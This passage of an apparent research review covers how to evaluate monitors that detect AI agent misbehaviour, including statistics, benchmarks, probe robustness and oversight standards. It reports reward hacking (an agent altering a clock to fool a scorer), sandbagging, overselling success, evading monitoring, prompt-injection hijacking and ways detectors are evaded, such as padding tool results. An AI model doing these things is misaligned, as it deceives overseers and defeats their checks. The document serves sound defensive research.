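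The same problem arises within a single episode. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different kinds of fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. It acknowledges that fields from the same episode may be correlated, so counting them all can overstate the effective sample size. Using only one field per episode would be safer, but the paper's main results are not calculated that way.

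Researchers often use the bootstrap to get a realistic interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with repeats allowed, and calculate recall on it. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the data contain repeated runs of the same task, each draw should take a task with all its runs.

If a developer tests a detector on ten runs of each of ten tasks in which an AI misbehaves, and the detector catches every run of six tasks but no runs of the other four, its recall is 60%. Treating the 100 runs as independent gives an interval of 50% to 70%, while resampling whole tasks gives 30% to 90%. The second interval is the right one to use because the developer has seen only ten kinds of misbehaviour, of which the detector catches six.

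Gao resampled whole cases 5,000 times. For the test on high-stakes requests, which fall into medical specialties, Gao resampled whole specialties. At the 5% limit, adding activations raised recall by 26 points, with an interval of 15 to 43 points. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points, with an interval of −2 to 22, so activations may not have helped there.

The bootstrap can understate the uncertainty about rare errors. If a test produced no false alarms, every new sample drawn from it will have none either, so the interval will run from 0% to 0%. The developer should then use the rule of three, with n as the number of tasks.

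A detector's measured recall can vary widely from one run to the next. In another calculation, Gao repeated the analysis of the hijacking test using only one of the ten attempts at each case, resetting the threshold each time. At the 10% limit, the recall of the detector without activations ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt. Each of these tests had only around 20 successful hijackings, and a developer who had made a single attempt at each case would have seen only one of these results.

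### Estimating prevalence from the number of alarms

Once a detector is scoring live traffic, an operator may want to know how common misbehaviour is. The share of sessions that raise an alarm is a mixture of true and false alarms:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

Solving for the prevalence, π, gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

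If a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 2.58% of sessions, the operator can estimate the misbehaviour rate without reviewing any alarms. The estimate is (0.0258 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 2% of sessions.

As with Hall and Thompson's AI auditors, the calculation becomes unreliable when prevalence is far below the false alarm rate. At the company's prevalence of 0.01%, the same detector would flag 1.0079% of sessions, and the estimate would depend entirely on the 0.0079 percentage points above the 1% false alarm rate. If the actual false alarm rate were 1.01% and the company assumed 1%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.023%, more than twice the real one. If the actual rate were 0.99%, the estimate would be negative.

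No realistic test can measure the false alarm rate that precisely. With 10,000 innocent sessions, the resulting error in the prevalence estimate is about 0.25 percentage points either way. That is tolerable if the prevalence is 2%, but it is 25 times the company's actual prevalence. With 3.8 million innocent sessions, the error would still be slightly larger than the prevalence itself. Reviewers would also have to be sure that almost none of those sessions contained misbehaviour, which is what the company is trying to find out.

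Reviewing alarms works much better here. The detector raises about 10,079 alarms a week, so if reviewers check a random 1,000 and find eight true ones, the company can estimate that about 80 of all the alarms are true. Dividing by a recall of 80% gives an estimate of about 100 misbehaving sessions a week. This estimate no longer depends on the false alarm rate, but it does depend on recall, which reviewers can't measure from alarms alone.

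### Counting the misses

If reviewers read only the sessions that raise alarms, they will never see the misbehaving sessions that the detector missed. The company's detector with d = 3 catches 46 misbehaving sessions a week at its 0.1% limit and misses 54. Reviewers would confirm those 46 and find no others, so the detector would appear to have 100% recall. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because it arises when only patients who test positive get the more reliable test that verifies the diagnosis.

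The remedy is to review a random sample of the sessions that the detector did not flag. This takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Auditing 5% of the unflagged sessions means reading about 50,000 of them, and reviewers should expect to find only two or three of the 54 misses. At five minutes per session, the audit would take about 100 people a week.

Even then, the result would be imprecise. If the audit found three misses, the best estimate of the total would be 3/0.05 = 60, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175, which corresponds to recall between 21% and 79%. If the audit found none, the company could be 95% confident that there were fewer than 59 misses and that recall was therefore at least 44%.

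Reviewers can find far more misses for the same effort by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the threshold. The table shows an audit of 5,000 sessions, a tenth as many as before, again assuming two bell curves.

| Score | Unflagged sessions | Misses among them | Share audited | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 29 | 1 in 3 | 9.5 |
| Next 90,000 sessions | 90,000 | 21 | 1 in 60 | 0.3 |
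| All lower scores | 900,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.002 |

This audit would find about ten misses, while 5,000 sessions chosen at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing any. To estimate the total, the company weights each miss by the number of sessions that the audited session represents, so a miss in the top group counts as three and a miss in the middle group counts as 60.

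One miss found in the lowest group would count as 1,800 and overturn the estimate. Such misses are also the most worrying, because a very low score suggests a kind of misbehaviour that the detector can't recognise at all. If the detector scored ten misbehaving sessions a week as if they were innocent, about nine would fall in the lowest group, and a weekly audit of 500 sessions from that group would find one about every 200 weeks. A company that wants to find such failures needs a second detector that works differently, or deliberate tests with new kinds of misbehaviour.

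The methods OpenAI lists for evaluating its detectors include red-teaming, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. A traffic audit can reveal missed misbehaviour only if it includes sessions that raised no alarm.

### Measured rates in real use

Few organisations have published rates of misbehaviour in real work. Zhang's study of coding agents, from the research organisation Transluce, drew on two sources, and its rates of about 2% come from only one of them:

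| Source | Severe evasion of monitoring | Severe overselling of success |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

Sampling error is small here, with an interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.3% for the first figure. The difference between the two sources is much larger, so an operator can't safely rely on a prevalence measured on someone else's traffic. Zhang also warns against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions and the sessions weren't assigned at random.

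A language model judged the sessions using a written rubric for each behaviour. It rated a case severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product. When refining the rubrics, the team took particular care to avoid wrongly rating cases as severe.

The judge is also a detector, so its errors affect the measured rates. If it had 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, correcting for those errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimate would reduce the 1.9% to 1.1%. With the same recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the correction would raise it to 2.3%, because the judge would miss more cases than it falsely flagged. The near-zero rates in Transluce's traffic favour the second assumption, since a judge with a 1% false alarm rate should have flagged about 36 innocent sessions for each behaviour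 there. But innocent work in SWE-chat may look more suspicious, which would make the false alarm rate higher there.

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a much larger search of tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and concealing uncertainty, each of which occurred in less than 1% of traffic. OpenAI had found no cases of scheming, sabotage or deliberate underperformance in real use.

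If a detector finds no misbehaviour in ten million runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about three in ten million. That limit covers only misbehaviour the detector can catch, so the limit on the actual rate is 3/(n × recall), where n is the number of runs. With 50% recall, the limit would be about six in ten million. With 1% recall, it would be about 300 in ten million.

Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts raise the same difficulty. Allowing only for chance variation, the interval for the rate is about two to 21 incidents per billion transcripts, and this doesn't account for incidents the search missed. Anthropic already knew about all four, which provides a small check on the search's recall. If it knew of no others, the search found all four known incidents, but by the exact binomial calculation its recall could still be as low as 47%. Incidents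 that people had already noticed may also have been easier to find than the rest.

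## Do test results hold for real misbehaviour in real use?

Test results often don't hold in real use. A recall or false alarm rate from a test applies to a deployment only if the test cases resemble those the detector will see there. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so an interval can be very narrow even when the measured rate is badly wrong for the operator's own traffic.

A detector's recall is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour:

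recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where w is each kind's share of all misbehaving cases and R is the detector's recall for that kind. Suppose a detector catches 90% of blatant sabotage and 20% of subtle sabotage. If nine in ten test cases are blatant, it will have a measured recall of 83%. If nine in ten of the invented company's 100 misbehaving sessions are subtle, it will catch only 27 of them a week. A developer who knew the real shares could correct for this. But no correction is possible if the test leaves out a kind of misbehaviour altogether, and the recall for each kind can itself change in a new setting.

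### Shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

Abbasi and colleagues found shortcuts in both benchmarks they used to test detectors of hijacked agents. In AgentDrift, the synthetic one, each category of session has its own template. The text "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary innocent training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits barely affected the text classifier, because many words in the templates also identified the category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no run without an attack. A rule that only checks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998.

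Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks that were not in the training data.

| What the detector reads | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| General features, such as session length | 0.48 | 0.74 |
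| General features and tool counts | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| General features and the sequence of tool calls | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Numerical summaries of each step's text | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Full text of every step | 0.52 | 0.996 |

Every detector from AgentDrift did about as well as guessing on AgentDojo. The last column shows that most of them could have done well there with the right training data. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful hijacking, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

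An attacker can also exploit a shortcut that a detector has learned. Several detectors had learned that tool results tend to be shorter in hijacked AgentDrift sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each malicious tool result, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the classifier with tool counts and from 68% to zero for the sequence model. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. A detector has no fixed recall against a system that adapts to it, so its average recall on test cases that don't adapt is not a lower bound on its recall in real use.

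### Unfamiliar tools

Agents regularly get new tools, and a detector that relies on tool names may be unable to interpret them. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarm rate, all known | False alarm rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
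| General features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| General features and sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The sequence model was the best of the three detectors on familiar tools, with an AUROC of 0.936, but the worst on unfamiliar ones. The classifier with tool counts lost its advantage over general features once about half of the calls used unknown tools. A developer who chose the sequence model for its AUROC could therefore end up with the weakest of the three detectors after a large update to the agent's tools.

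The sequence model failed because its training sessions contained no unknown tools. It represents every unknown tool with the same special input, which it therefore never learned to interpret. When Abbasi and colleagues tested it on a whole subject area left out of training, such as banking, the unfamiliar tools raised the scores of sessions without an attack by an average of 6.5 logits, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by nearly 700.

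Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training (dropout). The false alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unfamiliar. AUROC still fell from 0.943 with every tool known to 0.794 with none known, which is below the 0.830 from general features alone.

### Thresholds that move

A detector may still rank cases well in a new setting but need a different threshold. The detector that uses numerical summaries of each step had no gap like the sequence model's, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every unseen subject area. But with the threshold unchanged, its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 5% in medical and coding sessions and to 11% in web browsing. In banking, that threshold was too strict, and recall fell from 80% to 35%. At the invented company, a rise from 0.1% to 11% would give reviewers about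 110,000 false alarms a week instead of 1,000.

Much smaller changes can also make a threshold unreliable. In Gao's hijacking test, the calibration and test cases used the same benchmark, agent and type of attack, but different user tasks. Gao set a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. The main activation probe flagged 14 of the 75 innocent test cases (18.7%), and the detector that combined activations with visible information flagged 15 (20%).

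Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probe would have flagged 14 or more test cases only 0.17% of the time, even after accounting for random variation in the threshold. The threshold formula was correct, but it assumes that both sets of cases come from the same source.

The probe that averaged activations over the whole request erred in the other direction. With the 10% limit, it raised no false alarms and caught only four of the 38 successful hijackings. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise none about 6% of the time by chance. But an operator can't safely fix the problem by making every threshold a bit stricter, since this probe already missed most of the hijackings.

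False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of users. At the 5% limit, Gao's detector without activations flagged 2.7% of innocent cases, but both false alarms were among the 14 cases set in the messaging app Slack, a rate of 14%. Two alarms are too few to establish a rate, but an operator with many Slack users would want to check the Slack rate.

In two of Gao's other settings, the activation probe stayed within both limits. With the 10% limit, its false alarm rate was 2% on high-stakes requests and 8.7% on predicting refusals.

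### Model updates

Model updates are an additional problem for probes. A probe reads the internal activations of one particular model, and the same activations may mean something different after the developer updates that model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The four types of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests the model should refuse, but not misbehaviour by an agent. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample.

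Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 2% of combinations. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of combinations, depending on the method. In about one in seven, AUROC ended up below 0.70. These percentages are less precise than 2,520 combinations might suggest, because the combinations all come from two models and four datasets.

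Personal information probes had a large drop in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for refusal probes, even though one of the updates trained the model on refusals.

Changes in AUROC understated the loss of recall at strict thresholds. For high-stakes probes, the median fall was only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false alarm rate. These recall figures are noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 innocent prompts, so a 1% false alarm rate meant at most one false alarm.

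The updated models still contained most of the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on the new activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair also worked, and it needs no labelled examples. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, finds a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and feeds the converted activations to the old probe.

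Duan tried this repair on 111 combinations that needed one, and it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all of them, which was the study's lenient standard for success. The best repairs brought personal information probes back to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair assumes that the new model has the same architecture as the old one, so it might not work when a developer switches to an entirely new model.

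Detectors that read only text don't depend on a particular model's activations, but a model update can still change how an agent words its reasoning or what kinds of misbehaviour it attempts. Duan's experiments didn't cover those changes.

### Artificial misbehaviour

Real examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce, so researchers usually create their own. The simplest method is to instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the transcript.

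METR's MALT dataset, which Hall and Thompson used to test AI auditors, has 1,505 runs in which researchers prompted a model to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging (hiding what it can do) or sabotaging its task. Only 103 runs show unprompted reward hacking. METR also looked for unprompted sandbagging, but found only milder behaviour, such as agents giving up early.

METR had another model edit the reasoning from the prompted runs to remove mentions of the instructions, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The edited reasoning still states the plan openly, which makes the sabotage easier to detect. A real saboteur might never write its plan down, and METR's detectors became worse at recognising sandbagging when they couldn't see the reasoning.

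With access to the model's reasoning, METR's best detectors caught 78% of the sandbagging and 87% of the reward hacking at a 5% false alarm rate. The reward hacking figure is more relevant to real use because the behaviour was natural, but it probably overstates recall too. METR found those runs through unusual scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and automated classification, so the test would be missing subtler cases that none of these methods picked up.

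The detectors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so that the scoring system would measure only a thousandth of the real running time. A detector using OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

Another method is to train misbehaviour into a model, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice. The model then misbehaves without being told to, so there is no instruction to delete. But Duan's results suggest a risk for probes. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a probe that learns to tell the misbehaving model from the original may be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the misbehaviour. Developers can check for this by fine-tuning another copy of the original on harmless examples and seeing whether the probe flags it too.

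Researchers can also put a model in a situation that tempts it to misbehave and let it decide what to do, but the situation may not look real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by inventing a scenario and playing the user. They repeatedly showed a judge, also a language model, one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

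In scenarios designed to tempt a coding agent into reward hacking, the judge chose the test only 4.6% of the time. This is comparable to a detector that distinguishes tests with an AUROC of about 0.95. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the figure to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero even with the real materials. Making that scenario more plausible raised it to 15%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19%.

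The judge's errors may explain part of the low figure for the shutdown scenario, because it also tended to misclassify real conversations about harmful topics as tests. The sample of real use was also small. For the reward hacking scenarios, it was 25 transcripts from one author's coding work.

Unrealistic tests can teach a detector to recognise tests instead of misbehaviour. The model may also recognise an unrealistic test and behave better or misbehave differently. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring, but even the more realistic tests were usually recognisable as tests.

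### Uncertain labels

Recall and false alarm rates also depend on someone deciding which cases are misbehaviour. This is especially hard when the definition involves intent.

Suppose an agent writes a login page that fails to check passwords properly. If its reasoning includes a plan to break in later, most reviewers would call this sabotage. Without that passage, the same code could be an honest mistake, and the rest of the transcript may not show which it was. The hardest cases to detect are therefore often the hardest to label. If researchers keep only the cases that reviewers agree on, the test will contain too many easy ones, and measured recall will be too high.

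Kezendirane's reward hacking test avoids the question of intent by labelling what an agent did, but the transcript may not show everything that happened. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. When the scoring system ran the program, the program rewrote the robot's physical description so that its parts weighed almost nothing. The agent had already finished its work, and the log of its actions showed only ordinary edits to its own files.

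BenchShield adds records from the testing system, such as which files the scoring program read and where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs: 60 that followed a known exploit and 84 that were honest. BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of them and was right 96% of the time. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Labelling every run honest would have been right 58% of the time.

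That comparison exaggerates the weakness of transcripts, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a verdict required evidence from the run itself. Using transcripts alone, METR's best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking on MALT. The BenchShield result is still a good reason not to treat a reviewer's reading as the truth when the misbehaviour could have happened outside the transcript.

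Even a small share of wrong labels can make a detector's false alarm rate look much higher than it is. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes innocent but has not reviewed by hand, and METR estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong. A perfect detector would flag those mislabelled runs and appear to have a false alarm rate of 6%, which is 60 times the invented company's limit. METR avoided the problem by testing its detectors only on reviewed runs. A developer with too many runs to review could have people check only the highest-scoring ones, as with a calibration set.

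Test results also depend on how misbehaviour is defined. Zheng and colleagues note that benchmarks disagree about whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as reward hacking. In Abbasi and colleagues' transfer test, counting unsuccessful attacks as innocent raised the sequence model's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.51 to 0.65, although the detector had not changed.

### A precedent from hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It calculates a risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

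The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than its developer, Epic Systems, had reported. It raised alarms in 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its recall was 33%, its false alarm rate 17% and its precision 12%. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so most of its true alarms added little to what staff already suspected.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis imprecisely, by billing codes. The model may also have learned a shortcut, since it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for repeating their judgement.

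*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUROC in outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so results from a single hospital would not have been enough to judge the model either.

Epic's second version allows each health system to tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done so. They compared the sites at the thresholds that gave 60% recall:

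| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

On the same visits, the original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its precision at 60% recall was 7% to 14%. Local tuning may explain much of the improvement, but Epic had also switched to a more flexible type of model. Even after tuning, no single threshold would have suited all four sites. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of determining its own could have missed far more cases than it expected.

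### How much carries over

Test results can have some value outside the test. AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, was not trained on either of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It may have transferred because a hijacking is defined more by whether the actions serve the user's request than by the wording of a template.

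There are reasons to be cautious about AlignmentCheck's results. Its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. The detector also relies on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in AgentDrift, its AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. Although the detector ranked sessions well, most of its alarms with Llama would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

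Abbasi and colleagues also tested trained detectors on new tasks that used familiar tools and found no clear loss of AUROC. A company that adds customers but keeps the same tools may therefore have less reason to worry about its detector than one that gives its agents new tools.

Recalibrating on local traffic can recover some of the lost performance, even without labels. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled sessions from each unseen subject area and reset the threshold to flag the same share of sessions as before. This reduced the false alarm rate of the classifier with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. But the sequence model ranked the new sessions poorly, and after the same adjustment it would catch only 12–27% of hijackings if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

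The invented company can always control its reviewers' workload by setting the threshold on its own recent sessions. A threshold that flags the top 0.1% of them will produce about 1,000 alarms a week, as long as its traffic stays similar. The number of true alarms depends on how well the detector ranks the company's sessions. If it ranked them no better than chance, as the AgentDrift detectors did on AgentDojo, the reviewers would find about as much misbehaviour by checking the same number of random sessions.

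## What should be shown before a detector is switched on, and before it is relied on?

Before switching a detector on, a developer should show that it does more good than harm at the chosen threshold. Relying on it requires much stronger evidence. A company relies on a detector when it takes a risk it would avoid without one, such as letting agents change live servers without approval. The company then needs to know that the detector misses few of the dangerous cases.

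### Alarms and silence

Take the detector with d = 2, which has 14% recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 140. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

which is 0.86 here. In the million-session deployment, a session without an alarm still has a one in 11,600 chance of containing misbehaviour, compared with one in 10,000 for an average session. The alarms are worth reading, but nobody should feel safer about the other sessions.

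METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measured performance could inform how much monitoring, and what kind, a company needs to use a powerful agent safely. A simple rule gives an idea of how demanding this is. Suppose extra access makes each misbehaving session k times as damaging, and the detector prevents all the damage in the sessions it catches. The total damage is no higher than it was with the old access and no detector if

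k × (1 − recall) ≤ 1, or recall ≥ 1 − 1/k

To keep total damage constant, a detector needs 50% recall if greater access doubles the damage from each misbehaving session, and 90% if it multiplies that damage by ten. This assumes that the number of misbehaving sessions stays the same. A company might accept more risk in return for a large benefit.

For this decision, the developer should use the lower confidence limit for recall instead of the measured value, and calculate it for the cases that the new access makes dangerous. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that potential harm grows with an agent's access, so these cases may have been harmless before.

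Even a careful lower limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one detector missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method that generated them. By the rule above, a miss rate of 0.2% would justify access that makes misbehaviour 500 times as damaging, while a rate of 23% would justify access that makes it only about four times as damaging. According to AISI, showing that artificial attacks resemble real ones is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a developer should generate attacks by several methods and use the worst result.

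### Is a weak detector better than none?

With 1,000 checks a week, the detector with d = 2 would find about 14 misbehaving sessions a week, while checking random sessions would find about one every ten weeks. At $10 a check, each session the detector finds costs about $700. Developers can also use these real cases to fix the fault that caused them, and as a better test of later detectors than artificial misbehaviour.

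One objection is that the detector gives false assurance. If managers see 14 cases caught each week and drop an older safeguard that stopped 20, the company is worse off. The detector also takes up reviewers' time. The same 1,000 checks would find 46 misbehaving sessions with the d = 3 detector, so a weak detector can be a poor choice even when it beats random checks.

The risk of false assurance is a reason not to rely on a weak detector, but the company could still switch it on. In practice, it is hard to use a detector without relying on it, because people see its alarms but not its misses. A weekly report with both figures, such as "14 found, about 86 missed", would help. On balance, a weak detector is worth using to send alarms to reviewers if they have no better use for their time. Letting it block agents' actions is much harder to justify, because every false alarm would then stop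 legitimate work.

### Published standards

Gao proposes that every claim about a detector should come with a "contract" that has eight fields:

- Target: what the detector is meant to detect.
- Observability: what a rival detector without access to activations could see at the same moment.
- Identity: which cases count as the same, so that none appears in both training and testing.
- Timing: when the detector reads the score, relative to the action.
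- Unit: what one alarm counts against.
- Comparator: which simpler detector it has to beat.
- Calibration: which cases set the threshold, and by what rule.
- Cost: computing, review time and the harm done by intervening.

The evidence then supports one of three levels of claim. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires a probe to rank unseen cases well, which shows that the activations contain usable information about the target. The second, "restricted predictive value", also requires the probe to beat a competitive detector that uses only visible information. The third, "alarm-policy validity", requires a threshold that is fixed in advance and keeps false alarms within the limit on enough test cases. Recall must also reach a minimum chosen beforehand, and the developer must declare the costs.

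None of Gao's four settings reached the top level. The tests on high-stakes requests and refusals reached the second level, while those on hijacked agents and failed web tasks reached only the first. A detector can still be worth switching on without reaching the top level. The joint detector for high-stakes requests had 64% recall and a false alarm rate under 1%. It fell short partly because of Gao's 80% minimum, which Gao doesn't present as a universal standard.

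Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluating detectors of hijacked agents:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold, and with the area under the precision–recall curve, for stated prevalences such as 1% to 10%.
2. Say what kinds of innocent case the test contains, and give separate false alarm rates for each kind and separate recall for each kind of attack.
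3. Report how many of the tool calls in the test use tools from the training data, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data.
5. Include a simple text classifier to show how far wording alone separates the classes, and alter any cues that an attacker controls.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train on that benchmark, to show whether the task can be learned there.
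7. Hold ready-made detectors to the same standard, including their built-in decision rule.

These recommendations would help an operator predict how many alarms will be true, which Gao's contract doesn't cover because it has no field for prevalence. However, they set no minimum performance and leave out the burden alarms create and what reviewers do with them.

GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their models' outputs they monitor, what share of artificial attacks reach human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The artificial attacks should resemble real ones. These measures don't include false alarms, so a company could score well by flagging far too many outputs.

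monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out six claims for outside evaluators to test. The post is part of a series from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. The first claim is that detectors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. The second is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", and the third is that the detectors themselves are trusted. The post deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, and concentrates on whether someone would notice an agent subverting a detector and disclose the incident. As worded, these three claims contain no required recall or false alarm rate, so an evaluator needs something like Gao's contract to decide whether the second one is true.

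Under all the standards, a ranking measure such as AUROC is not enough to justify deployment. Abbasi and colleagues, like Gao, want the threshold chosen before the test and the detector compared with a simple text detector. GovAI and Apollo Research pay more attention to the system around the detector, including which sessions it never monitors.

They also want outsiders to check the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. AISI's results support outside checks because the choice of attacks could move the miss rate from 0.2% to 23%, so the company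 that built the detector shouldn't be the only one choosing them.

### Better than a cheap alternative?

A detector is worth adding only if it improves on what the operator already has or could easily get. The natural comparison is with a text classifier that takes little compute to run, trained on the same labels and held to the same limit on false alarms. Each detector needs its own threshold, because a threshold of 0.8 can give different false alarm rates on two detectors.

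In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text classifier raised recall from 38% to 64% at the 5% false alarm limit. Part of the gain could come from a slightly looser threshold, because the actual false alarm rate also rose, from 0.3% to 0.7%. But the text classifier alone needed a 5% false alarm rate to reach 67% recall, so the joint detector produced roughly one-seventh as many false alarms for about the same recall.

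Adding activations did not improve detection of hijacked agents. At the 5% limit, the detector without activations caught two of the 38 successful hijackings and the joint detector caught one. At the 10% limit, both caught the same 22.

The strength of the baseline may explain some of this difference. The baseline for hijacked agents included forecasts from Qwen-14B, a larger language model than the one whose activations the probe read, while the baseline for high-stakes requests used only the words. But a stronger baseline doesn't always remove the gain from activations. The baseline for predicting refusals also used Qwen-14B, and activations still added 11 points at the 5% limit, with a 95% interval of 8 to 14.

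Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from text that the baseline can read, so an unlimited text detector could in principle do as well as any probe. A gain from using activations means that they make the information easier to extract, but it isn't evidence that the probe has found a hidden intention. In Gao's measurements, reading the activations added less than 0.1% to the model's running time, so a probe that only matches a large language model could still be a good replacement for it.

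The invented company should report the gain as a number of sessions. If the text classifier finds 14 misbehaving sessions a week with 1,000 checks and the new detector finds 46, switching adds 32. Splitting the checks between the two could find more or fewer than 46, depending on how many of the same sessions both would catch.

### Good detection, bad intervention

Acting on an alarm can do more harm than the problem it was meant to prevent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent was about to fail its task (ordinary failure, not misbehaviour). The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

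Suppose a share p of tasks would fail without the critic. Intervening rescues a share r of these, but it also disrupts a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded. (This d is not the effect size.) The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d).

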